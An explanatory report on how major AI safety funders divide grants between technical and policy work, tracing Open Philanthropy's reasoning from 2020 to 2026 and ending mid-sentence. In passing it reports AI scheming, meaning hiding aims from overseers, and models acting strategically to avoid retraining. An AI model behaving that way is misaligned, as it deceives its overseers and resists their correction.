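# How major AI safety funders explain their split between technical and policy work

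## What does a funder decide when it splits money between technical and policy work?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Companies and governments pay for some of this work, and a handful of philanthropic funders pay for much of the rest. These philanthropic funders support technical research on AI systems and policy work on the rules that govern those systems. Every funder that supports both has a split between them, even if nobody there deliberately chose it.

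The choice depends on marginal value, meaning the good that the next dollar does, rather than the average good of all the dollars so far. For example, a donor might believe that research on AI systems matters far more than legislation and still give the next grant to a think tank, because the good research teams already have all the money they can use.

### Who pays, who chooses and what they publish

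The largest sums come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Good Ventures gives mostly on the advice of an organisation that began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator (GiveWell, 2017). The organisation became independent in June 2017 as Open Philanthropy and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes its people as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. Other donors now contribute more than they used to, with over $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that this outside money went mostly to global health, so Good Ventures probably still supplies most of the money Coefficient Giving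 directs to AI.

Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants. *Grantmaking Process* describes an investigator who finds a candidate, spends a month or more looking into it, and then argues the case to senior colleagues. If they agree, the organisation recommends the grant to whichever outside body holds the money, often Good Ventures. That body has the final legal say, but over 99.5% of the grants that staff had conditionally approved went on to receive funding. Some senior staff also have small pools for "discretionary" grants, which skip the standard approval.

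Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that each fund's database will list the vast majority of its grants, usually within a few months. Until mid-2025, most grants also had a page with a short summary of the work, which makes the older ones easier to classify. Some entries combine similar grants. In rare cases, staff omit a grant because publicity could endanger the recipient or undermine the work, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. These concerns are more likely to apply to a lobbying effort than to a paper on the inner workings of a language model, so the omitted grants are probably weighted towards policy.

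Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, received through another charity. A changing group of outside evaluators, the Recommenders, estimate the marginal value of funding each applicant. A procedure called the S-process turns their estimates into grant amounts, which Tallinn can adjust at the end. SFF publishes a table with the round, donor, recipient, amount and purpose of each grant, although the purpose is often listed only as "General support". Many entries for 2026 list Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a source of the money. Tallinn also made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, and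 he has posted an overview of his giving for each of those years.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises donors. According to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, it offers tailored recommendations on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats to people who give more than $1 million a year. After Longview's staff investigate and make a recommendation, the donor either pays the recipient directly or contributes to one of Longview's three funds, of which the Frontier AI Fund is the most relevant here. Longview reports grant outcomes to the donors it advises. A public list of its funds' grants may therefore leave out gifts that donors made directly on its advice.

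These funders also have ties to one another. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) lists a $15,162,840 grant towards Longview's operating costs (a later Open Philanthropy listing gives $15,961,273), and Moskovitz's name now appears in SFF's records. When Longview or SFF claims to fill a gap left by other funders, those funders may include some of its own backers.

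### Sorting the grants

Technical work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems safer or to measure their dangers. For example, SFF's 2026 list includes $35,000 to Stanford University for "Lean Verification for Safe AI" (Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check). Policy work, which funders usually call governance, covers research, advice, advocacy and institution-building aimed at laws, standards and norms. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $475,000 in the same round. Capacity building pays for the training, careers, events and infrastructure that support both kinds of work. One example is the $12,000 for the AI events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

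Mixed grants go to organizations that do both technical and policy work, with no published split of the money between the two. For example, Apollo Research received $315,000 for "AI scheming and governance work", where scheming means that an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the grant paid for experiments and how much for policy advice.

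Funders' own headings don't always separate technical from policy work. A listing by My Research Connect divides Coefficient Giving's AI fund into technical research, governance and policy, and capacity building. But *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, groups the same organisation's AI grantmaking under "visibility", "safeguards" and "capacity". Visibility includes both tests of dangerous capabilities and journalism about AI, and safeguards include both methods for controlling AI systems and proposals for legislation, so a total for either heading would not show how much went to technical work and how much to policy.

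The comparisons below therefore sort each AI safety grant into one of four categories (technical, policy, capacity or mixed) by its stated purpose or, if that is only "general support", by what the recipient does. For instance, METR tests the capabilities of AI models, and Berger and Oehlsen also credit it with helping to develop the safety policies that AI companies adopt, so general support for METR counts as mixed. The comparisons exclude grants with no evident link to AI safety, such as SFF's grants for work on longevity and animal communication. Each comparison gives two totals, one counting all mixed grants as technical and the other counting them all as policy. Capacity grants are kept separate in both.

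The gap between the two totals can be large. In the four example grants above, counting the mixed grant as technical gives technical work $350,000 and policy $475,000, so the technical share is 42% of the money that is not capacity building. Counting the mixed grant as policy cuts that share to 4%. These four grants were hand-picked, so they aren't evidence of SFF's real balance, but they show why a single percentage would be misleading.

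### How a split comes about

The most obvious way to split money between technical and policy work is to set a budget for each in advance. Open Philanthropy set one for technical work when it announced a $40 million request for proposals, but this fixes the split only if policy work has a budget too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also sets budgets in advance, but it doesn't divide them into technical and policy work. For 2026 it planned $10–20 million for a Main Track and $2–4 million each for a Freedom Track, concerned with concentrations of authority, and a Fairness Track, concerned with people who lack power. Technical and policy applicants compete within every track. These figures are not binding. The 2025 Freedom Track had an estimate of $2–4 million, but its Recommenders recommended $13.99 million, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

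A funder can instead give each kind of work its own team and tell both teams to fund whatever clears a common bar. Suppose that the next dollar does less good the more money a field already has. Let *t* be the amount spent on technical work and *p* the amount spent on policy work, and let *M*ₜ(*t*) and *M*ₚ(*p*) be the good that the next dollar would do in each. Both teams keep going until the next dollar is only just worth spending:

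*M*ₜ(*t*) = *M*ₚ(*p*) = the bar

The supply of good projects on each side determines the ratio of technical spending (*t*) to policy spending (*p*); nobody chooses it directly. It is also the best ratio for that total, because if the next dollar did more good in policy than in technical work, moving a dollar from technical work to policy would do more good overall.

Coefficient Giving seems to work roughly this way. It has a separate AI governance and policy team, whose head wrote *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, and a staff member's recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), refers to "our ROI bar" (return on investment). A weakness of this approach is that two teams may not be able to apply the same bar. For goals as hard to measure as a lower chance of catastrophe, Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative comparisons and rankings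 than on formal estimates of cost-effectiveness, so one team's judgement could be stricter than the other's for years without anyone noticing.

Hiring decisions also affect the split, though a budget wouldn't list them that way. According to the same recruiting post, a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. A funder has reason to make the job sound large in a recruiting post, but even if each hire moved only half that much, the choice of which team gets the next two hires would determine where about $30 million goes.

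The remaining possibility is that a funder has no target, and the split is the sum of many individual decisions. SFF comes closest to this. Its Recommenders judge applicants one by one, and nobody aims for a particular split between technical and policy work. The result can also depend heavily on who is judging. In 2025 the Freedom Track's Recommenders put $1,561,000 towards the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, while the Main Track's put in $46,000.

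### The reasons funders give, and what each predicts

Coefficient Giving compares whole causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress more money could buy). A funder can ask the same questions about technical and policy work within one cause. If importance drives the split, the grant record should lean the same way every year, even as staff and fashions change. If tractability drives it, money should shift soon after one kind of work becomes more feasible, as when a legislature takes up AI bills or AI models begin to show misbehaviour that researchers could previously only theorise about. If neglectedness drives it, the funder should lean away from whatever others support and pull back when a new donor arrives, though checking this requires the other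 funders' grant records too.

Some reasons for the split, such as the supply of good applicants, have more to do with the practicalities of grantmaking than with the merits of the work. The 2026 recruiting post describes "critical gaps" for which Coefficient Giving has not received good applications. If supply is the constraint, a funder would probably spend less than it budgeted on a call for proposals when strong applicants are scarce and more when they are plentiful, and it would start creating organisations of its own.

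The other constraint is staff time, though people disagree about how much it limits grantmaking. The post claims that when Coefficient Giving hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF found this hard to believe. They said SFF takes people on for a month or two to move millions to groups that seem good and underfunded, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. They also named five organisations that they said could absorb an extra $10 million. Someone from Coefficient Giving's side replied that a good organisation may still have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because its extra plans fall below the bar, because its new needs arose soon after its last grant, or because it is waiting in the queue. They added that new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps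 and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

A shortage of staff seems a fair but partial answer, though only the queue is strictly a matter of staff time. A real shortage should lead to large grants, many renewals, and a jump in spending some months after a round of hiring. It explains low total spending more easily than a tilt towards technical or policy work. To explain a tilt, the shortage would have to be worse in one team, or one kind of grant would have to take longer to check.

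Timing can favour either technical or policy work. A funder that expects powerful AI soon will prefer work that produces results quickly, and the recruiting post gives shorter AI timelines as the reason for shifting effort towards new organisations. In a grant record, this should appear as a cluster of grants around a date or event, with less money for slow projects such as doctoral training. Timing is hard to separate from tractability, since a bill before a legislature makes policy work both more feasible and more urgent.

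Finally, a donor may face legal or reputational limits. American private foundations operate under tight restrictions on lobbying. Coefficient Giving can support lobbying projects through the several outside funding bodies it works with, so the law affects how it routes the money more than whether it can make the grant. If legal limits matter, we would expect policy grants to favour research over advocacy, or advocacy money to come from a different legal body. Reputational limits are harder to document. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, an appeal for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, claims that many funders are "too PR-sensitive" to support potentially controversial work, but the fund competes for the same donations and the appeal names no particular grant. A funder constrained by reputation might never support a kind of recipient that similar funders do, though it might also avoid those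 recipients because it has a low opinion of them.

Grants that match a funder's stated reason do not prove that the reason motivated them, because other reasons would often lead to the same pattern of grants and the funder may have written its explanation after awarding the money. A clear mismatch is more informative because it shows that the stated reason was at most one of several.

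## Why did Open Philanthropy expand its policy grantmaking?

Open Philanthropy made its first grant with an AI policy motive in 2015, but for years it published little about its reasons. Luke Muehlhauser, who came to head its AI governance and policy team, explained them in 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and wanted grants that would make a good outcome more likely. He thought it was hard to know which policies would do that.

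### The doubts of 2020

A policy grant usually funds work towards an intermediate goal, such as a law or a safety standard, that the funder hopes will lead to better outcomes later. Most funders worry about whether they can reach the goal, but Muehlhauser also worried about whether reaching it would help. He called this problem "sign uncertainty", because he couldn't tell whether the effect would be positive or negative. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise the risk by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Faster AI development might help, because economic growth makes politics less zero-sum, or it might hurt, because everyone would have less time to prepare.

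He illustrated the cost of this uncertainty with made-up numbers. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. On average it yields 40 units, at $25,000 each. A second grant has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units

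The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit now costs $50,000. If the funder would pay at most $40,000 a unit, only the first grant would qualify. Open Philanthropy practises "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures to get a few large successes. Muehlhauser argued that a funder using this approach can accept more grants that do nothing than grants that do damage. He had met sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a grant would help or harm, more often in AI governance than in grants to machine learning researchers for technical alignment work. Other things being equal, his argument therefore favoured technical work.

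The same numbers suggest why he funded research on policy rather than staying out of it. If a study could reveal in advance whether the second grant would backfire, the funder could cancel it in those cases, and the average yield would rise from 20 units to 40. The study would be worth up to 20 units. (Muehlhauser doesn't take the example this far, and real studies settle much less.)

Most of the policy grants therefore went to research, institutions and people. Open Philanthropy paid for research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, including work by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford University. It also funded scholarships, career advice, and training and advice for governments, such as the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional staff. It backed a few goals outright, including better methods for gaining "high assurance" in AI systems, meaning strong grounds for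 trusting that a system will behave as intended. But Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals to promote, because his expectations about their effects kept changing as he learned more.

Muehlhauser listed 37 Open Philanthropy grants made at least partly for AI governance reasons, 17 of them from 2020. He roughly guessed that 22 of the 37 went almost entirely to governance work, including 14 from 2020. By number of grants, the expansion had begun while Open Philanthropy still didn't know which policies it wanted. Muehlhauser warned that annual spending in the area varied widely with staff time and the available opportunities, so the increase in 2020 is weak evidence of a plan.

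### What Nunn-Lugar is meant to show

Muehlhauser cited an example from the end of the Cold War as evidence that governance work can matter. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, and Carter stayed afterwards to help the senators' staff draft a bill. The resulting programme gave former Soviet states hundreds of millions of dollars and expert help to dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

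Muehlhauser concludes from this only that governing a technology can sometimes greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He says he is not claiming that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons or that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority. He also accepts that Open Philanthropy might never fund AI governance work with as much impact.

The case is also an imperfect example of what philanthropy can do. In a later account that Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, Carter and a colleague say that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The foundations may have hastened and improved a law that was coming anyway. A donor could still consider that well worth the money, but it would be a smaller achievement than causing the law. One success also doesn't show how many other foundation-funded reports had no effect.

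### Twelve ideas, tentatively

By April 2023 there was a list of goals. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, proposed measures that he guessed would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Nine of them concern the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, or the chips those companies use:

- export controls on the most capable models
- security features in cutting-edge chips
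- tracking of those chips, with a licence for anyone assembling a large cluster
- a licence to develop a frontier model
- strict information security for such models
- safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor
- reporting of AI incidents
- clearer liability for the harms that AI causes
- a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly

Two more proposals would have the government pay for research, one on defensive information security and the other on alignment, interpretability and model evaluation. The last proposal would loosen antitrust rules slightly so that companies could cooperate on safety. The alignment proposal blurs the line between policy and technical work, since a policy grant that won government money for alignment research would indirectly fund technical work, possibly with far more money than the grant itself cost.

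Muehlhauser had little confidence in these ideas, which he presented as his own and not Open Philanthropy's, and he told readers that the post shouldn't convince anyone. He wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that many could do net harm. To his knowledge, nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail for immediate use.

Still, his views had shifted on both questions he had left open in 2020. He now favoured tighter regulation if it targeted frontier models. On the worry about laxer countries, he guessed that the United States could act first and then persuade others to join, as it had with its chip export controls of October 2022. On faster development, he now weakly expected subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He had weakly favoured those subsidies a year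 earlier and wrote that more analysis could change his mind back, so his new view did little to resolve the sign uncertainty.

He thought that the United States generally over-regulates, but that the danger from AI was large enough to warrant ambitious regulation. He cited a survey in which half of the responding experts saw a reasonable chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The survey is evidence about the stakes, but a licensing scheme could still fail or backfire however large the danger.

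### The 2024 call

In July 2024 the policy team invited applications from anyone, through Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance. It named six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as model evaluations, security standards and ways to govern computing power
- policy development, meaning government proposals worked out in enough detail for policymakers to debate and carry out
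- frontier company policy, such as "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a particular precaution if a model reaches a particular capability
- international governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, on how and when transformative AI could arrive and what could go wrong

The policy development item addressed the lack of detail Muehlhauser had complained about a year earlier. But the list stays close to the caution of 2020, since almost every item is about developing, checking or explaining ideas, and none is about campaigning for a bill. Open Philanthropy was also willing to consider training programmes, other projects and general support for organisations, including 501(c)(4)s, which are American non-profits with more freedom to lobby than ordinary charities.

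Staff judged applications on six criteria: the project's theory of change (how it would reduce catastrophic risk), the applicant's track record, the applicant's strategic judgement, and the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. They wanted applicants to identify how their project could fail or do harm, focusing on the most likely and largest risks, so the application form now addressed the worry that a project might do more harm than good. They typically preferred to give new grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider a larger renewal once they had evidence of success. They suggested that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders.

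Open Philanthropy argued that AI safety needed more money because it was neglected. It estimated that philanthropists motivated by catastrophic AI risk gave less than $200 million a year, against roughly $10 billion for climate change in 2022, although it wasn't sure the two figures were comparable. More than 20 other donors had asked to hear its recommendations, and together they would probably give over $50 million in 2024. This is a decent argument for spending more on AI safety, but the estimate covers technical and policy work together, so it can't explain why policy in particular should grow.

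In October 2024, Open Philanthropy reported that it was thrilled by the number of strong policy applications but didn't have enough staff to investigate them all. It kept the call open and raised the bar, which meant rejecting some proposals that it would previously have taken forward. If the technical team didn't raise its own bar, the shortage of policy grantmakers would have shifted the split towards technical work. The technical team may have been just as stretched, though.

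### Four changes, and what they explain

In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen gave the fullest official account of what had changed since 2020. They quoted Muehlhauser's old questions about regulation and acceleration, then described four developments. AI had advanced quickly, with spending on AI data centres passing $200 billion in 2024. More experts had come to share the concern about worst-case risks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all called for a global effort to reduce them. Researchers had begun to see some of the feared behaviour in real systems, such as models acting strategically to avoid retraining. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, had come to treat AI as a matter of national power.

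Berger and Oehlsen were also more willing to name policies they liked than Muehlhauser had been in 2020. Under "safeguards", they gave examples of national policy work they found valuable, including two proposals to make large AI developers adopt certain safety and security practices: California's SB 53 and the federal Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. They added that Open Philanthropy had funded only some of the examples.

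None of the four developments shows that regulation would do more good than harm. Faster progress and wider concern make the question more important. The new evidence helps a little more, because a regulator who knows what misbehaviour looks like can write a better test for it. The geopolitical change strengthens the doubt of 2020, which was partly that domestic rules would give less careful countries an advantage. Berger and Oehlsen think it very important that democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states in AI, so they have to count any slowing of American companies as a drawback.

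Higher stakes can justify a risky grant all the same. Take Muehlhauser's second grant and multiply both the possible benefit and the possible harm by ten. The average yield rises from 20 units to 200, and the cost of a unit falls from $50,000 to $5,000. The grant clears the bar easily, although it is exactly as likely to backfire as before. (If help and harm were equally likely, the average would remain zero however high the stakes.)

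A tenfold rise in the stakes would make technical grants ten times better too. Rising stakes can therefore explain a larger budget for AI safety as a whole, but a larger share for policy needs a reason that applies more to policy than to technical work. The published statements contain a few. One is political opportunity, since Muehlhauser observed in 2023 that the political landscape could shift quickly and had recently done so. Another is that policy grants have better targets, because a requirement to test a model seems less likely to backfire than regulation in general. Shorter timelines may also matter, because research on whether a policy would help loses much of its value if it is finished after the decision.

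It seems that urgency outweighed the uncertainty of 2020, and that a narrower choice of policies reduced that uncertainty somewhat. Berger and Oehlsen still acknowledge substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement over how different policies would affect risks and benefits, and describe their approach as testing different strategies and adapting to the results.

### A separate policy director in 2026

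In July 2026, Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, gave its US policy work separate leadership. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would oversee US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance & Growth Fund. He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works to speed up scientific and industrial progress, with early support from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who had helped to recruit Watney, renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy" and kept the option of making some US grants during the handover.

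Watney says he supports policy philanthropy because many of the institutions needed for the transition to advanced AI don't exist yet, and donors can help build them. He wants well-vetted ideas to be ready and thoughtful people to be present to debate the trade-offs. Carter's report and the meeting with the two senators closely fit that description. Watney's reasoning is also a return to the thinking of 2020, because someone can want better institutions without knowing which laws those institutions should pass.

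Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explained a much larger expansion. The organisation expected to commit over $1 billion that year, up from $351 million in 2025, because transformative AI might arrive within a few years and because grantees needed time to grow before an expected wave of new donors. These totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", so they don't measure policy giving. The post mentions Watney's appointment as part of an aggressive hiring effort and names staff time as the main obstacle to doing more, a problem the policy team also had in October 2024.

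Coefficient Giving had also sped up its approvals, and a typical grant in this work now needed active sign-off from only one person besides its investigator. If the same applies to policy grants, Muehlhauser's example shows why that is risky, since skipping a check is more serious when a grant might do harm than when the worst likely result is a wasted grant.

### Limits on what the money can support

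Berger and Oehlsen favour policy work that keeps AI safety bipartisan, because of how the American government makes policy. They are sceptical of regulation that wouldn't reduce worst-case risks, and they often find proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. The 2024 call similarly excluded governance work without major relevance to catastrophic risk, so a group working on biased hiring software would be unlikely to get a grant from this budget, however good its work.

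Within those limits, Open Philanthropy says it wants to fund people who disagree. It cites two studies from groups it had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other found that current models didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack.

The donors also set limits. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it wouldn't enter new causes in the near term. It explained that each new cause took a lot of its leaders' time and energy, and that they wanted to have fewer strategies and feel more committed to them. It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. The announcement doesn't name the sub-causes, so on its own it isn't evidence of a limit on policy grants.

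Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, has given a different explanation. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises a podcast in which Habryka claimed that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka said a project's reputational risk had to be not only low but obviously low. This is an outsider's account of a donor's motives, and Good Ventures' own explanation was about time and attention.

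A later change gives some support to part of the claim. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy's chief executive wrote that Good Ventures was now open to considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case, which implies that the range had been narrower before. Such a limit would be hard to reconcile with a commitment to bipartisanship, since staff who want support from both parties need to be able to fund work that conservatives trust. They could take a rejected proposal to other donors, but according to Open Philanthropy those donors gave far less and didn't act on most of its recommendations.

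A political limit of this kind also affects the split between technical and policy work. Technical research, such as the study of a neural network's inner workings, is rarely seen as right-of-centre, so the limit would restrict policy grants but have little effect on technical ones. Relaxing it gives policy grantmaking room to grow, even if nobody at Coefficient Giving has changed their mind about the merits of policy.

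### The charge of undue influence

Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that Open Philanthropy meant to fund "practice and influence" as well as research, so that governments and companies would take up good ideas. In October 2023 Politico published a hostile account of the results, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to think tanks that advise Washington.

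Critics objected partly to the risks this money drew attention to. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that talk of existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, added that Congress has little patience for technology and may act only once. If he is right, attention to one risk comes at the expense of others. A spokesperson for RAND, one of the think tanks, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

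The other objection was that Open Philanthropy's policy work could benefit AI companies it had ties to. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Raji feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help introduce licences for advanced AI that only a few companies could afford. Muehlhauser's 12 ideas included licences. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, denied that money was the motive. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies in particular and so help smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems and wouldn't need a licence. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy.

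Levine and Raji seem to have different companies in mind. Licensing could help small firms that never build a frontier model because, as Levine said, they would avoid the cost. It could hurt newcomers trying to catch up with OpenAI, since they would have to meet a requirement that OpenAI could easily meet. The idea that Anthropic was directing the effort behind the scenes is less convincing, because its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, saying it "looks like picking winners".

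Levine also stressed Open Philanthropy's distance from Horizon, whose founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Even then, he said, Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. But when Open Philanthropy introduced the first 15 fellows, it called the scheme "our Technology Policy Fellowship". Politico also found a 2022 document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and didn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine's claim of distance looks weaker for the first class of fellows than for later ones.

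Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) renewed the charge with new documents. It described how Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), moved to the Biden White House and hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of CSET's work at the time. Buchanan then helped design restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

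The documents show that people from an organisation Open Philanthropy funded reached powerful jobs, but they are much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy directed policy from outside. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary while he was in government, but the federal government reimbursed it each month. It would also be odd for Open Philanthropy to have paid for the chip controls, since Muehlhauser was still writing in 2023 that they had both pros and cons. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them. It also reported that in 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

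By September 2026, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, the movement Politico had linked to Open Philanthropy, for spreading AI "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

Political attacks of this kind, fair or not, may lower the value of further policy grants. In *The Flood*, a 2026 essay about the money AI company employees may soon put into politics, Leicht warns that funding a field too narrowly and visibly rouses opponents and creates suspicion. Leicht describes AI safety in Washington as a handful of advocacy organisations with much the same tactics, and recommends building a wider range of organisations before the new money arrives. If Leicht is right, another large grant to the same few groups could do harm even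 when their proposals are good, because opponents could attack the grant itself.

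## Why did Open Philanthropy launch a $40 million technical call in 2025?

Open Philanthropy's technical staff had used open calls since at least 2021, while its policy team issued its first in 2024. The technical staff's February 2025 request for proposals differed from their earlier calls in the amount of money and the kind of research it was for.

### The calls of 2021 and 2023

The 2021 call was about alignment, which Open Philanthropy described as creating AI systems more capable than their designers that robustly try to do what those designers intended. It asked for projects that worked with deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. Asya Bergal, posting as abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, listed four research directions:

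- measuring and forecasting risks
- improving the human feedback used to train AI systems
- interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a neural network
- making AI systems truthful and honest

Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over up to two years. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* reports a total of $16,604,737 awarded in April 2022. The interpretability money went largely to university researchers, such as David Bau at Northeastern and Roger Grosse at Toronto.

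Two more calls followed in November 2023, this time about what AI systems could do and how they would affect the world. Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, presented them as a way to inform a dispute between experts who expected AI to outperform human professionals at virtually every task within decades and others who thought people were overstating what language models could do. One call funded benchmarks (standard tests) of language models acting as "agents" that carry out tasks by themselves. Coefficient Giving expected those grants to range from $300,000 to $3 million. The other, much broader call covered studies of real-world effects, such as randomised trials of whether access to a language model makes people more productive. Coefficient Giving warned that it was more likely to reject these proposals.

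A typical benchmark grant gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 to test models on web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants (Good Ventures, *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*, listed under March 2024). A test like this can show that a model is becoming dangerous, but it doesn't make the model safer. Of these three calls, only the one from 2021 had funded work to make models safer.

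### A very small team

Ajeya Cotra, who ran technical grantmaking, was also trying to hire in October 2023. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. She told potential applicants that this level of funding was "far away from where it should be at equilibrium". She thought the total could readily double or more with more people to evaluate grants, do research and run operations. Every team working on catastrophic risks was short of staff, but she believed hers was probably the most understaffed.

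By about 2020 or 2021, Open Philanthropy's technical safety team had three members, plus half of Bergal's time. All three left for other roles in 2021, and for a while nobody was in overall charge. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, handled the larger grants, while Bergal handled the smaller ones, including a call that one of the departing members had started (presumably the 2021 call). Then Karnofsky and Bergal moved on too. Cotra took over in late 2022 and spent her first months on emergency grants to organisations hurt by the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, which depended on the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Muehlhauser worked on AI governance throughout this period, so the policy side had continuity that the technical side lacked. That alone could have tilted the split towards policy without a deliberate decision.

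Cotra also mentioned something that makes the staffing story less tidy. Technical giving in 2022 and 2023 was considerably higher than in the several years before, when more full-time staff had worked on it. A simple identity shows how this can happen:

annual giving = number of grantmakers × grants per grantmaker × average size of grant

A small team can give away a lot of money by making large grants or many grants at once. If Cotra's estimate for 2022 includes the $16.6 million from the 2021 call, those grants account for about two-thirds of the year's total. The amount given didn't depend on headcount alone, though a shortage of staff could still have meant that the team missed many new projects because nobody had time to look for them.

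Alexander Berger, the chief executive, similarly wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks, which includes biosecurity and AI policy as well as technical AI safety. Grants in that area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff had only doubled. He aimed to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the following few years, provided that enough grants were cost-effective.

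Part of his argument came from the loss of the Future Fund. Where it has no better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done by funding a field rises with the logarithm of the total. If *F* is the total funding and *k* measures how productive the field is, then:

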